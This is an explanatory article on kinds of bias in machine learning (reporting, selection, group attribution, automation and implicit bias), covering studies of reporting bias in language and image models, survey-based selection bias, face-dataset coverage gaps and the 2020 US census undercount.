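# Types of bias in machine learning: reporting, selection, group attribution, automation and implicit bias

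## The five categories and where the list comes from

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples. People collect, describe and select those examples and act on the predictions, and at each step their habits and assumptions can push the result in one direction, which is called bias. Google's Machine Learning Crash Course, a free online course for people who build models, popularized one way of sorting these biases into five categories: reporting, selection, group attribution, automation and implicit bias.

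Comment filters are one example of bias in machine learning. Some websites use a model to score reader comments between 0 and 1 for toxicity, roughly the chance that a comment is rude enough to drive people out of the discussion. The tutorial *Bias and Fairness in NLP*, by Mitchell, Prabhakaran and colleagues, shows scores for some harmless sentences. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The likely cause is the training data. If people online mention deafness or mental illness mostly in insults and quarrels, and the training data contain too few ordinary sentences with these words, the model learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

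The target population is all the people, things or events the model has to make predictions about, which here means every comment that readers will post. The sampling frame is the source from which the builders draw examples, perhaps the archive of a single newspaper. A label is the answer that goes with a training example ("toxic" or "not toxic"), and an annotator is a person who supplies labels or descriptions.

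Many of the labels in a dataset are judgements, even though they look like facts. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, describe junior lawyers who sort documents for a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. When a batch contains almost nothing relevant, the lawyers still tend to mark a few documents as relevant, because finding none would feel like not doing the job. A model trained on their labels also tends to mark irrelevant documents as relevant.

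| Category | Sub-form | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | | Records of an event or property do not match how often it occurs |
| Selection bias | | The choice of examples makes the dataset differ systematically from the target population |
| | Coverage bias | Part of the target population is missing from the sampling frame |
| | Non-response (participation) bias | Some groups agree to take part less often than others |
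| | Sampling bias | The collector does not draw examples at random from the sampling frame |
| Group attribution bias | | People treat what is true of some individuals as true of their whole group |
| | In-group bias | People favour members of their own group, or traits they share |
| | Out-group homogeneity bias | People see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own |
| Automation bias | | People favour an automated system's output over other information even when the system is wrong |
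| Implicit bias | | People rely on assumptions from their own experience that do not hold generally |
| | Confirmation bias | People handle data in ways that favour what they already believe |
| | Experimenter's bias | A builder retrains a model until it gives the result the builder expected |

### Other meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has several other uses in machine learning, and some of them have nothing to do with error. One is the bias term, a number inside a model. In the simple linear model y′ = b + w₁x₁, it is b, the prediction when the input x₁ is zero. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an amusement park that charges 2 euros for entry and half a euro for every hour of the visit. The bias is 2 because nobody pays less than 2 euros.

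The bias-variance trade-off concerns how flexible a model is. In *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a lecture for a machine-learning course at the University of Illinois, Hoiem describes bias in this sense as the error of a model too simple to capture the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. A more flexible model reduces that error, but it also fits the noise in its training set more closely, so it has higher variance, meaning that its predictions change more from one training set to the next.

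Real Python's *bias* defines statistical bias as the difference between an estimator's expected value and the true value of the quantity. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate from data. Suppose someone estimates a city's average income by ringing home telephones in the afternoon, when most people with jobs are out. Repeated surveys will give slightly different figures, scattered around a number that is too low. A larger sample reduces the scatter but not the gap between that number and the true average. Hoiem calls an estimate statistically biased if it misses the true value even with infinitely many samples. This definition fits the telephone survey but not every biased estimator, since some approach the true value as the sample grows.

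In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic way in which human perception or thinking departs from reality. Confirmation bias and optimism bias are examples. Barriere (2024), in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, also counts optical illusions, such as a picture of a chessboard where a dark square in the light and a white square in shadow look different although both are the same grey.

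In public debate, "bias" mostly means unfair treatment of people because of race, income, religion, gender and similar characteristics. Emory and Grossman distinguish this from a statistical tendency using the example of a die loaded to favour sixes. A gambler who hides the loading cheats the other players, but a student who uses the same die cheats nobody if the teacher rewards the whole class for sixes and permits any method. They also hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong, because a model can reproduce the wages of an unfair decade with perfect accuracy and still perpetuate the unfairness.

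One event can involve several of these meanings of bias. Hoiem describes a face-recognition system, trained mostly on white faces, that matched a Black woman to a suspect in an armed robbery and carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and had no connection with the crime. The police treated the high-confidence match as objective, then arrested and charged her. In this account, the training images differed from the people the police used the system on, the officers deferred to the system, and an innocent person was harmed. One wrong match cannot prove that the training images were to blame, since every such system makes some errors. Proving that would require comparing error rates across groups.

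### Prejudice and systematic error

The fairness entries in Google's glossary define two senses of "bias", both distinct from the bias term in a model. The first is stereotyping, prejudice or favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others, which includes automation bias, group attribution bias, implicit bias and their sub-forms. The second is systematic error introduced by a sampling or reporting procedure, which includes selection bias and reporting bias.

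Separating the two senses helps anyone looking for a fault, because they require different evidence. Systematic error is a property of a dataset, so an investigator can look for it by comparing the dataset with reliable figures about the target population. Prejudice and favouritism are tendencies of people. They may leave traces in the data, but to establish them an investigator usually has to observe how builders, annotators or users make decisions, or change what those people see and compare their decisions. Automation bias is a sort of favouritism towards machines, but it fits a little awkwardly beside prejudice because it need not involve the training data. A clerk who accepts a wrong recommendation shows automation bias even if the model learned from flawless examples.

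In practice, the two kinds of bias often contribute to each other. An annotator's stereotype becomes a systematic error once it affects enough labels. In the other direction, Google warns that convenience sampling, which means taking whichever examples are easiest to get, can make group attribution bias worse, because people then generalise about a group from atypical members.

### From Mitchell's talks to a standard list

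The list took shape at Google around the work of Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in computer vision and language. A Stanford Law School talk announcement described Mitchell as technical lead of the company's machine-learning fairness effort. Parts of the list appear in Mitchell's talks, one or two at a time. Mitchell (2017), in *The Seen and Unseen Factors Influencing Machine Perception of Images and Language*, named overgeneralization. An abstract for the University of Maryland's *CLIP Colloquium* named selection bias and announced a model that learned facts about the visual world by using reporting bias, or what people choose to mention.

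Google released its fairness module in October 2018, and Dice covered it that month in *Google's New Machine Learning Curriculum Aims to Stop Bias Cold* (2018). According to Google's launch post, *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning*, the company's engineering education and fairness teams built the one-hour self-study module and added more than a dozen fairness entries to the glossary at the same time. The post illustrates the subject with a photograph of bananas, which people may describe without mentioning yellow unless the colour strikes them as unusual.

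Mitchell's best-known talk, "Bias in the Vision and Language of Artificial Intelligence", which KDnuggets' *Bias in AI* recommended to beginners, also opens with the bananas. Mitchell gave it at Stanford on 12 March 2019, according to the schedule of the course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning* (2019). This lecture cannot have been the module's source, because it came five months after the module and its slide of definitions refers students to Google's glossary. The two most likely share material because both originated in Google's fairness team.

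Mitchell's slides, which Hoiem reuses with permission, group seven biases by whether they affect data or interpretation. The slides list reporting bias, selection bias and out-group homogeneity bias under data, and confirmation bias, automation bias, overgeneralization and the correlation fallacy (mistaking correlation for causation) under interpretation. The crash course omits overgeneralization and the correlation fallacy, puts out-group homogeneity bias with in-group bias under group attribution, and gives implicit bias its own heading.

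Both are selections from a much larger set. Mitchell and colleagues name eleven human biases in data and another thirteen in its collection and annotation, including the halo effect, the anecdotal fallacy and the bias blind spot. "Historical unfairness" is one of the eleven. It reached the crash course years later. The copy of the page that Google was serving in May 2024 had exactly five categories. A copy from November 2024, Google's *Fairness*, has a sixth, historical bias, for data that accurately record an unfair world.

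The list of five had spread by then. Barriere repeats the five definitions almost word for word in a survey of biases in language models and adds another category, representation bias. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Types of bias*, presents "five categories of bias" as the most prevalent ones. Google calls its biases only "common" and notes in the page summary that they are not exhaustive. Its list is for teaching. Google offers no survey of failed models that produced the five categories and no theory of why there should be five, so a fault may fit two of them or none. Another of its courses, Google News Initiative's *Bias in Machine Learning*, teaches a different short list that includes latent bias.

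### How uneven inclusion distorts a dataset

Reporting bias and selection bias share one piece of arithmetic. Let x stand for a kind of person, event or property. Its true share of the target population is p(x), and its inclusion rate r(x) is the chance that a given case of x ends up in the dataset. The share of x that one should then expect in the data, q(x), is

q(x) = p(x) · r(x) / Σ p(x′) · r(x′)

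where the sum runs over every kind x′, so that all the shares add up to 1.

The crash course uses book reviews as its example of reporting bias. Suppose x has two values, strong opinion and mild opinion, and that 30% of a book's readers feel strongly about it while 70% feel mildly. If 10% of the strong group and 2% of the mild group write reviews, then 1,000 readers produce 30 strong reviews and 14 mild ones. Strong opinions make up 68% of the reviews but only 30% of the readers. If both groups wrote at a rate of 5%, there would be 15 strong reviews and 35 mild ones, so strong opinions would make up 30% of the reviews, the same as their share of readers.

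Equal rates are the only way to get that result. Write p for the true share of strong opinions, and r₁ and r₂ for the inclusion rates of the strong and the mild group. The share in the data is

q = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂)

If q equals p, then r₁ must equal the denominator, p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, so (1 − p)(r₁ − r₂) = 0. If both kinds of reader exist, 1 − p is not zero, so r₁ = r₂. With any number of kinds, the data keep the true shares only when r is the same for every kind.

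The size of the rate makes no difference to the expected shares. A dataset that catches one reader in a thousand is undistorted on average if it catches every kind of reader at that rate, and a dataset of millions is distorted if it does not. What counts is the ratio of the rates, as the formula shows when one writes it in odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₂

In the example, readers with strong opinions are five times as likely to write a review, so the odds that a review expresses a strong opinion are five times the odds that a reader holds one. Collecting ten times as many reviews in the same way would not change this factor. A sample that represents the population in one property may also fail to represent it in another. For example, reviewers might match all readers in the strength of their opinions and still be much younger.

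An investigator cannot detect any of this from the reviews alone. A share of 68% could come from a readership in which 30% feel strongly and write reviews at five times the rate of the others, or from one in which 68% feel strongly and everyone writes at the same rate. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs information from outside the dataset about either the true shares or the inclusion rates.

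## How to check for reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common things are in reality and how often people write about them. At the time, many programs that collected general knowledge from web pages and books treated a claim as more reliable the more often they found it. This method fails for much ordinary knowledge because people seldom write it down.

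Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Phrases such as "my eyes" and "her eye" appeared 18.5 million times, but the same phrases with "spleen" appeared only 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Such gaps can lead a program to absurd conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its records from that time included only famous people.

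Reporting bias comes mainly from a habit of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with a few unspoken rules. Under one of them, the maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners assume that a man has two legs and that a pencil is yellow, so speakers mention the man with one leg and the blue pencil. A second cause, according to Gordon and Van Durme, is that people write about what they value or find interesting. A report on a forest fire lists the houses destroyed and usually leaves out the chipmunks killed.

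Rarity alone therefore does not predict what people will mention. A scratch on someone's left arm is unusual but too trivial to write about, while brown hair is common and still appears in descriptions of people. The distortion also varies with the kind of text, since sports pages and business pages over-report different things. Finding out how far a particular dataset departs from reality requires measuring it.

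### A check in four steps

1. Choose a quantity for which a benchmark exists outside the dataset. Official statistics will do, and so will a fact that needs no statistics, such as that nearly everyone has a spleen.
2. Count how often each category appears in the data.
3. Divide each count by the benchmark figure for that category.
4. Compare the results across categories.

The result of the division is a proxy for the inclusion rate. Only differences between inclusion rates distort a dataset, so a single result can't show whether the dataset is distorted.

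Gordon and Van Durme give figures for traffic accidents that suit this check. They compare the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appear in the web text. Dividing these figures gives the last two columns.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash | Compared with cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
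| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 | about 18,000 |

For every million miles of travel, web text contains about 1 mention of a car crash, 22 of a motorcycle crash and 91 of a plane crash. The actual crash rates per million miles are 2.6, 8.2 and 0.013, so plane crashes get roughly 18,000 times as many mentions per actual crash as car crashes do. A program that judged danger by counting mentions would rank flying as the most dangerous of the three, when it has by far the fewest crashes per mile traveled.

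The factor of 18,000 is only illustrative, because the two sets of figures do not cover the same events. The crashes all happened in one country in one year, while people on the web also write about foreign crashes, old crashes and crashes in films, and thousands of pages may discuss the same one. The phrase count also misses people who write "I had an accident" about a car crash. Better figures might make the factor much smaller, but even if it is a hundred times too large, plane crashes still get 180 times the attention.

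Whether "murdered" or "breathed" appears more often also depends on how one counts. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, extracted 41,215 claims that a person may breathe and only 16,890 about murder, partly because it discards claims about murder that do not mention a victim. Repeated text, such as song lyrics, inflates some counts, and many matches for a search word have nothing to do with the subject. It helps to read a random sample of the matches and reduce the count by the share that are irrelevant.

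Whether a mismatch is a fault depends on what the model has to predict. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a program for analysing grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, not on how often cats really meow.

### Do language models inherit the distortion?

A language model learns to predict words from the words around them. It can combine hints from many sentences, so it might infer facts that no sentence states. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to estimate how often events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in an American's lifetime, and compared these estimates with the models' scores for each verb in sentences such as "The person is ___".

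The models did better than raw text counts on some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, and worse on others, such as breathing. Overall, they were further from reality than the text counts were. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models exaggerated rare events the most. BERT, for example, overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it learned partly from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

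A weakness of this kind of test is that it measures which word a writer would put in the gap, rather than how often something happens, and a writer really is unlikely to choose "breathing". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's word probabilities would match the probabilities of events only if its training text consisted of faithful reports in true proportion. Asking a model what is typical is a fairer test.

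Researchers have checked for reporting bias in the colours of objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, where the most common colour for bananas was again green, so their answer key had the same bias as the training text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) instead asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colours.

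If people leave out the obvious, they should name colours least often for objects that have only one usual colour. The book counts fit this. Objects such as carrots appeared with a colour word 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as cars and shirts. Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT complete sentences like "Most bananas are ___". On average, the models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the text counts (about 0.63) than with the human ratings (about 0.42). CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, came closer to people than the text-only models did when all of them received the same extra training on colours. Paik and colleagues concluded that learning from text alone naturally limits understanding.

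That limit did not last long for colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same benchmark. For objects with one usual colour, always choosing the colour most frequent in the book counts is right 44% of the time. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82% and Google's largest PaLM model 81%. As the models grew, their answers kept moving closer to the human ratings but stopped moving closer to the text counts.

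Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Large models may have learned that a word like "most" calls for the typical colour, or they may have picked up typical colours from longer passages. The text counts cover only phrases of two or three words, so they would miss a sentence describing ripe bananas as yellow. If the models did learn from longer passages, part of the apparent reporting bias comes from the counting method.

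All these models are now old, but a recent test with images found a fault that may have a similar source. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), two Qwen models defaulted to "warm" in a four-way colour judgement and scored no better than chance, possibly because words for warm colours are especially common in text. A third Qwen model did not default to "warm", and neither did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

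### What image captions leave out

Captions are a second place to look for reporting bias, because models that handle images learn from them what to notice. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's ideas to predict four kinds of language that people leave out of captions:

- **Spatial:** people write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters.
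- **Counting:** "a group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and few readers care about the number.
- **Negation:** nobody looks at a picture of a cat and a dog and writes that it contains no parrots.
- **Temporal:** if a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will come down afterwards.

They then searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with the short descriptions that websites attach to them. The search words included "left of" and "under" for space, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Because a search for "under" also finds phrases like "jeans under $25", they read 100 matches of each kind to estimate how many were genuine. Number words appeared in 8.8% of captions, but only an estimated 1.7% of captions used them to count something visible in the picture.

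| Kind of language | Estimated share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP models' scores | Chance | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% | 98.5% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% | 92.3% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% | 64.7% |
| Temporal | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% | 97.0% |

For comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions. The shares are small, but they do not complete the four-step check because there is no benchmark to divide them by. A benchmark would require an estimate of how many of the images show, for example, a group of countable objects.

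The scores in the table come from tests in which a model matches an image with the right caption or, for some models, states a number. OpenCLIP, a family of open models that learned from LAION by matching captions with images, scores below chance on negation. Each image in that test comes with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", and three of them deny something true of the object. A model that ignores the word "not" ranks those three above the correct one.

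Kamath and colleagues also tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, to see whether scale would solve the problem. More computing power made no difference to the spatial and temporal scores. It helped a little with negation, where the error stayed around 87%. It helped more with counting, but reaching human level would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The counting result may overstate the models' ability, since the test images came from LAION, which also supplied their training data.

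Captions in other languages did not help either. A model also trained on translated captions did worse on three of the four tests, and its score on the fourth, negation, rose only from 11.5% to 15.5%. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The scaling tests are good evidence that scale cannot help OpenCLIP, but weaker evidence about models that generate text. OpenCLIP is trained only to pick the right caption out of a batch. The main objects in the picture are usually enough for that, so the model can ignore "left of" even when a caption includes it. The spatial score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that generates text, rose from 38% in the smaller version to 62% in the larger one, although its other scores barely changed.

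The best evidence of reporting bias comes from a small experiment. Kamath and colleagues paid people to describe 100 photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned images, under four sets of instructions. Because the photographs stayed the same, any large difference in the captions had to come mainly from the instructions.

Under COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to earlier or later events. New instructions to include negations, temporal language, counts and spatial language raised these numbers to 52 and 44. Captions with counts rose from 23 to 39, and those with spatial language from 8 to 14. Instructions from another dataset, PixMo, which cover counts and positions, produced slightly more of those two than the new instructions did, but only 12 captions with negations and 1 with temporal language. People evidently can describe all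 these things, but usually see no reason to unless they are asked.

Asking for longer captions does not replace asking for specific kinds of information. When the minimum length rose from 8 words to 50, caption writers added more of what they already tended to mention. Half the captions included a count and a fifth used spatial language, but none contained negations or temporal language.

In a final experiment, Kamath and colleagues tested whether more counting data would improve a model. They trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. An equal amount of ordinary data, with about 7% counting, raised it to 50.7%. The difference between the two scores is about 19 questions out of 507. The additional examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting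 questions, so the experiment supports using more counting data but does not test captions written under the new instructions.

### Results from newer models

The closed models in the comparison date from 2024, and the best of them had already nearly solved the spatial and temporal tests and scored above 90% on counting. Their training data are secret, so we can't tell from their scores whether better data or greater scale was responsible.

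Newer results on counting are mixed. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models with little time for reasoning. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 74%. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right in 52% of cases. Yet the same model made no mistakes on 50 artificial images with up to 60 dots. It can clearly use number words, so a lack of captions that give counts does not explain its errors well. A more likely cause is that objects in crowded photographs overlap and hide one another.

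Training data may also have changed. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) notes that models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 have seen massive amounts of counting data. If so, their counting scores would no longer depend on what people happen to write in ordinary captions.

Harder counting tests can measure something other than reporting bias. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on scenes with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice. The best model answered every question about a set of objects correctly in 13% of cases, compared with 96% for people. To do well on this test, a model has to recognise that two views show the same object, so a low score is not a sign of reporting bias.

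*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name the safety features a scene lacks, such as a guard on an angle grinder. Most of the missing objects the models named were correct, but they overlooked more than half of those on the reference list. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct in 92% of the objects it named and found 45% of the list, while GPT-5.4 was correct in 75% and found 35%. OpenCLIP's problem was misreading the word "not", whereas this task requires a model to think of the absent object by itself.

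### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators for the missing information. They need to be asked for each kind of information by name, since instructions about counts and positions produced almost no temporal language. When asked what is absent from a picture, they also need to know which absences matter, because the list is otherwise endless. Jiang and colleagues asked only about absences related to safety. After training on 8,770 images with captions of this kind, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model found 51% of the missing objects instead of 6%. Some of that gain may reflect patterns specific to this dataset, because the test captions were produced by the same process.

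Having a language model write the captions does not avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data under instructions to include counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the data, but Kamath and colleagues estimated from a hand-checked sample that only 6.0% of the data contained genuine counting. Many of the other matches were mistakes, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

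To check existing text, Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal what the writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Shwartz and Choi tried to improve language models' predictions with sentences of the second type, but accuracy usually fell, partly because the models handled negation badly.

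An outside benchmark is still necessary after any of these repairs. It should come from measurements, official statistics or people's direct judgements, such as the colour ratings collected by Paik and colleagues. If it comes from the same sort of text as the training data, a model can score well by repeating the bias.

### Reporting bias in medicine

In medicine, "reporting bias" usually means that researchers publish or withhold results depending on what the results show. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, on average one will look like a real effect by chance. If the researchers publish only that one, readers will believe the drug works.

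For medical trials, the check again uses a source outside the published record. Researchers often register a trial before it begins and list the outcomes they intend to measure, so a reviewer can compare that list with the published paper and look for missing or changed outcomes. Grice's explanation does not apply here. Writers don't mention that bananas are yellow because readers already know it, but readers of a medical journal cannot guess a result that nobody published. A model that learns from published trials can therefore overstate how well treatments work, even if it summarises every paper correctly.

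## How to tell coverage, non-response and sampling bias apart

The three forms of selection bias differ in where people drop out between the target population and the dataset. Survey researchers have long studied these three points because surveys, like training sets, are used to draw conclusions about a large group from a smaller one.

### From the target population to the data

*TED-On* (2019), which adapts survey theory to data from online platforms, describes how a survey narrows the population step by step. Researchers first look for a sampling frame, such as a telephone list or a population register, that matches the target population as closely as possible. They draw a sample from the frame and contact the people selected. Some refuse or never answer, and the rest are the respondents.

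| Step | Who drops out | Bias if the loss is uneven | Remedy during collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population to sampling frame | People who are not on the list | Coverage bias | A more complete list |
| Sampling frame to drawn sample | People on the list whom the researchers do not pick | Sampling bias | A random draw |
| Drawn sample to respondents | People who refuse or do not answer | Non-response bias | More answers from the groups that refuse most |

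The inclusion rate r(x) is therefore a product of three chances:

r(x) = f(x) · d(x) · a(x)

Here f(x) is the chance of being in the frame, d(x) the chance that the researchers draw someone who is in it, and a(x) the chance that a person they draw will answer. The chances multiply, so if renters are half as likely as homeowners to be on the list and half as likely to answer, they are a quarter as likely to end up in the data. If f(x) is zero for some group, no change to the later steps can get that group into the data.

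A frame can also contain people who do not belong in it, such as former residents on a city's telephone list. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) calls this overcoverage and counts it as a coverage error too.

Survey researchers use "sampling error" to cover both sampling bias and chance, since even a perfectly random draw will differ a little from the frame. *balance* (2023), which presents software for adjusting samples, notes that the margin of error in a published poll covers only sampling error. A narrow margin is therefore no evidence that the frame was complete or that the people who refused resemble those who answered.

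Coverage and non-response are separate errors, but *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* points out that they often occur together. People who are hard to find may also be hard to persuade to take part, so adding them to the sampling list can just replace undercoverage with non-response.

### Google's two sets of definitions

The crash course defines coverage bias as data not selected "in a representative fashion". This is almost the same as Google's definition of selection bias as a whole, which is choosing examples in a way that does not reflect their real-world distribution. Under this wording, a survey skewed by refusals would also have coverage bias, so the term would no longer help identify the source of the bias.

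In Google's glossary, coverage bias means that the population in the dataset does not match the population the model makes predictions about. This definition is easier to use because it gives an investigator two populations to compare. It also covers cases where the data represent one population well but someone uses the model on another, such as when a hospital trains a model on a random sample of its own patients and then sells it abroad.

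The glossary's wording is too broad, because refusals can also leave the wrong population in a dataset. It is best to use "coverage bias" only when people had no chance of being included because they were missing from the sampling frame.

The glossary is also clearer about non-response. The crash course mentions only "participation gaps", while the glossary specifies that some groups opt out at different rates from others, which distorts the data.

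For sampling bias, both pages recommend random collection. Survey researchers consider a sample random if every member of the population has a known chance above zero of being selected, even if those chances are unequal. They may therefore deliberately draw more people from a small group and adjust for it afterwards by weighting.

Researchers who test language models also use "selection bias" to mean some models' tendency to pick certain positions in multiple-choice questions, such as option A, whatever the option contains. This meaning is unrelated to how people collect data. A tester can check for this bias by reordering the options and seeing whether the model picks the same answer or the same position.

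### The product survey in numbers

The crash course illustrates the three sub-forms with surveys about a new product. Suppose that 10,000 people have bought either product A or its competitor B, with 6,000 owning A and 4,000 owning B. If 80% of A owners and 20% of B owners will buy A next time, that is 4,800 + 800 = 5,600 people, or 56% of all owners.

In the first survey, the surveyor has a list of A owners only. Of the people on it, 80% plan to buy A again, so the estimate is 80%.

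In the second survey, the list is complete, and the surveyor invites 1,000 people at random, about 600 A owners and 400 B owners. Half of the A owners and 90% of the B owners refuse, which leaves 300 A owners and 40 B owners. Of these, 240 + 8 = 248 plan to buy A, so the estimate is 248 out of 340, or 73%.

In the third survey, the surveyor emails everyone and stops after the first 200 replies. The people who reply quickly are unusually keen on A. The 200 replies come from 170 A owners, of whom 90% plan to buy it, and 30 B owners, of whom 30% do. The estimate is (153 + 9) / 200, or 81%.

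| Survey | Bias | A owners among respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | None | 60% | 56% |
| List of A owners only | Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Random invitations, uneven refusals | Non-response | 88% | 73% |
| First 200 replies | Sampling | 85% | 81% |

The first and third surveys produce nearly the same wrong estimate for different reasons, so an investigator can't identify the bias from the estimate alone. The investigator also needs to see the list, the rule for choosing people from it, and each group's response rate.

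The three surveys also differ in how far the surveyor could correct them afterwards by reweighting the answers to the true mix of 60% A owners and 40% B owners. Reweighting would correct the second survey completely, because the people who refused had the same plans as other owners of the same product. It would lower the third survey's result only to 66%, because the quick repliers in both groups were more enthusiastic than other owners. It couldn't correct the first survey, which has no answers from B owners to reweight.

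The refusal rates in the second survey match the crash course's statement that B owners were "80% more likely to refuse", since 90% is 1.8 times 50%. But that ratio alone does not determine the size of the bias. If 10% of A owners and 18% of B owners refused, B owners would still be 80% more likely to refuse, yet the estimate would be 57%, close to the true figure. The bias would be smaller because A owners would be only 1.1 times as likely to answer as B owners, compared with five times as likely in the second survey.

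The third survey may also have some non-response, since a few people would never have replied to the email. The two losses differ in who made the decision. A person whose reply would have arrived 201st was left out because the surveyor stopped collecting replies, which is a fault in sampling. Someone who ignored the email chose not to take part, and waiting longer would not have helped.

### Coverage gaps in face datasets

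In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a dermatological scale of skin types to sort the people in two face-analysis benchmarks. They found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. They then built a new dataset balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the systems came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++.

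The highest error rate in *Gender Shades* was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, and the lowest was 0.8%, for lighter-skinned men. A benchmark with few darker faces can hide a gap this large. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set and a system misclassified 34.7% of them, those errors would add only 1.7 percentage points to its overall error rate.

The IJB-A and Adience figures describe public benchmarks, not the companies' own training data. They explain how such errors could go unnoticed but do not prove what caused them.

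According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had responded to the audit by updating their systems and had substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. It also found similar gaps in an Amazon system that the first audit had not tested.

Many datasets still have few faces with dark skin. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found in *TrustSkin* that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a facial expression dataset, had dark skin. Their model's accuracy at recognising expressions differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) checked several widely used face datasets against a ten-step skin-tone scale and found that none had a significant share of faces in the five darkest tones. These included FACET and FairFace, which were designed for testing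 fairness.

These counts are uncertain. *Skin Tone in the Wild* used a model to estimate the tones, and Cabanas and colleagues warn that lighting strongly affects how dark a face appears in a photograph. *Skin Tone in the Wild* also treats 10% of faces per tone as the ideal. Equal shares are useful in a test set, which needs enough faces of every tone to measure errors, but coverage bias depends on whether the data match the people the model will be used on.

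### The US census undercount

The 2020 US census aimed to count everyone, so it had no sampling step. To find out whom it had missed, the Census Bureau ran a separate sample survey, the Post-Enumeration Survey, and matched the people in it to their census records. *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022) gives the results.

| Group | Net error in the census count |
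|---|---|
| Total population | −0.24% (not statistically different from zero) |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −2.79% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
| Non-Hispanic white people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |

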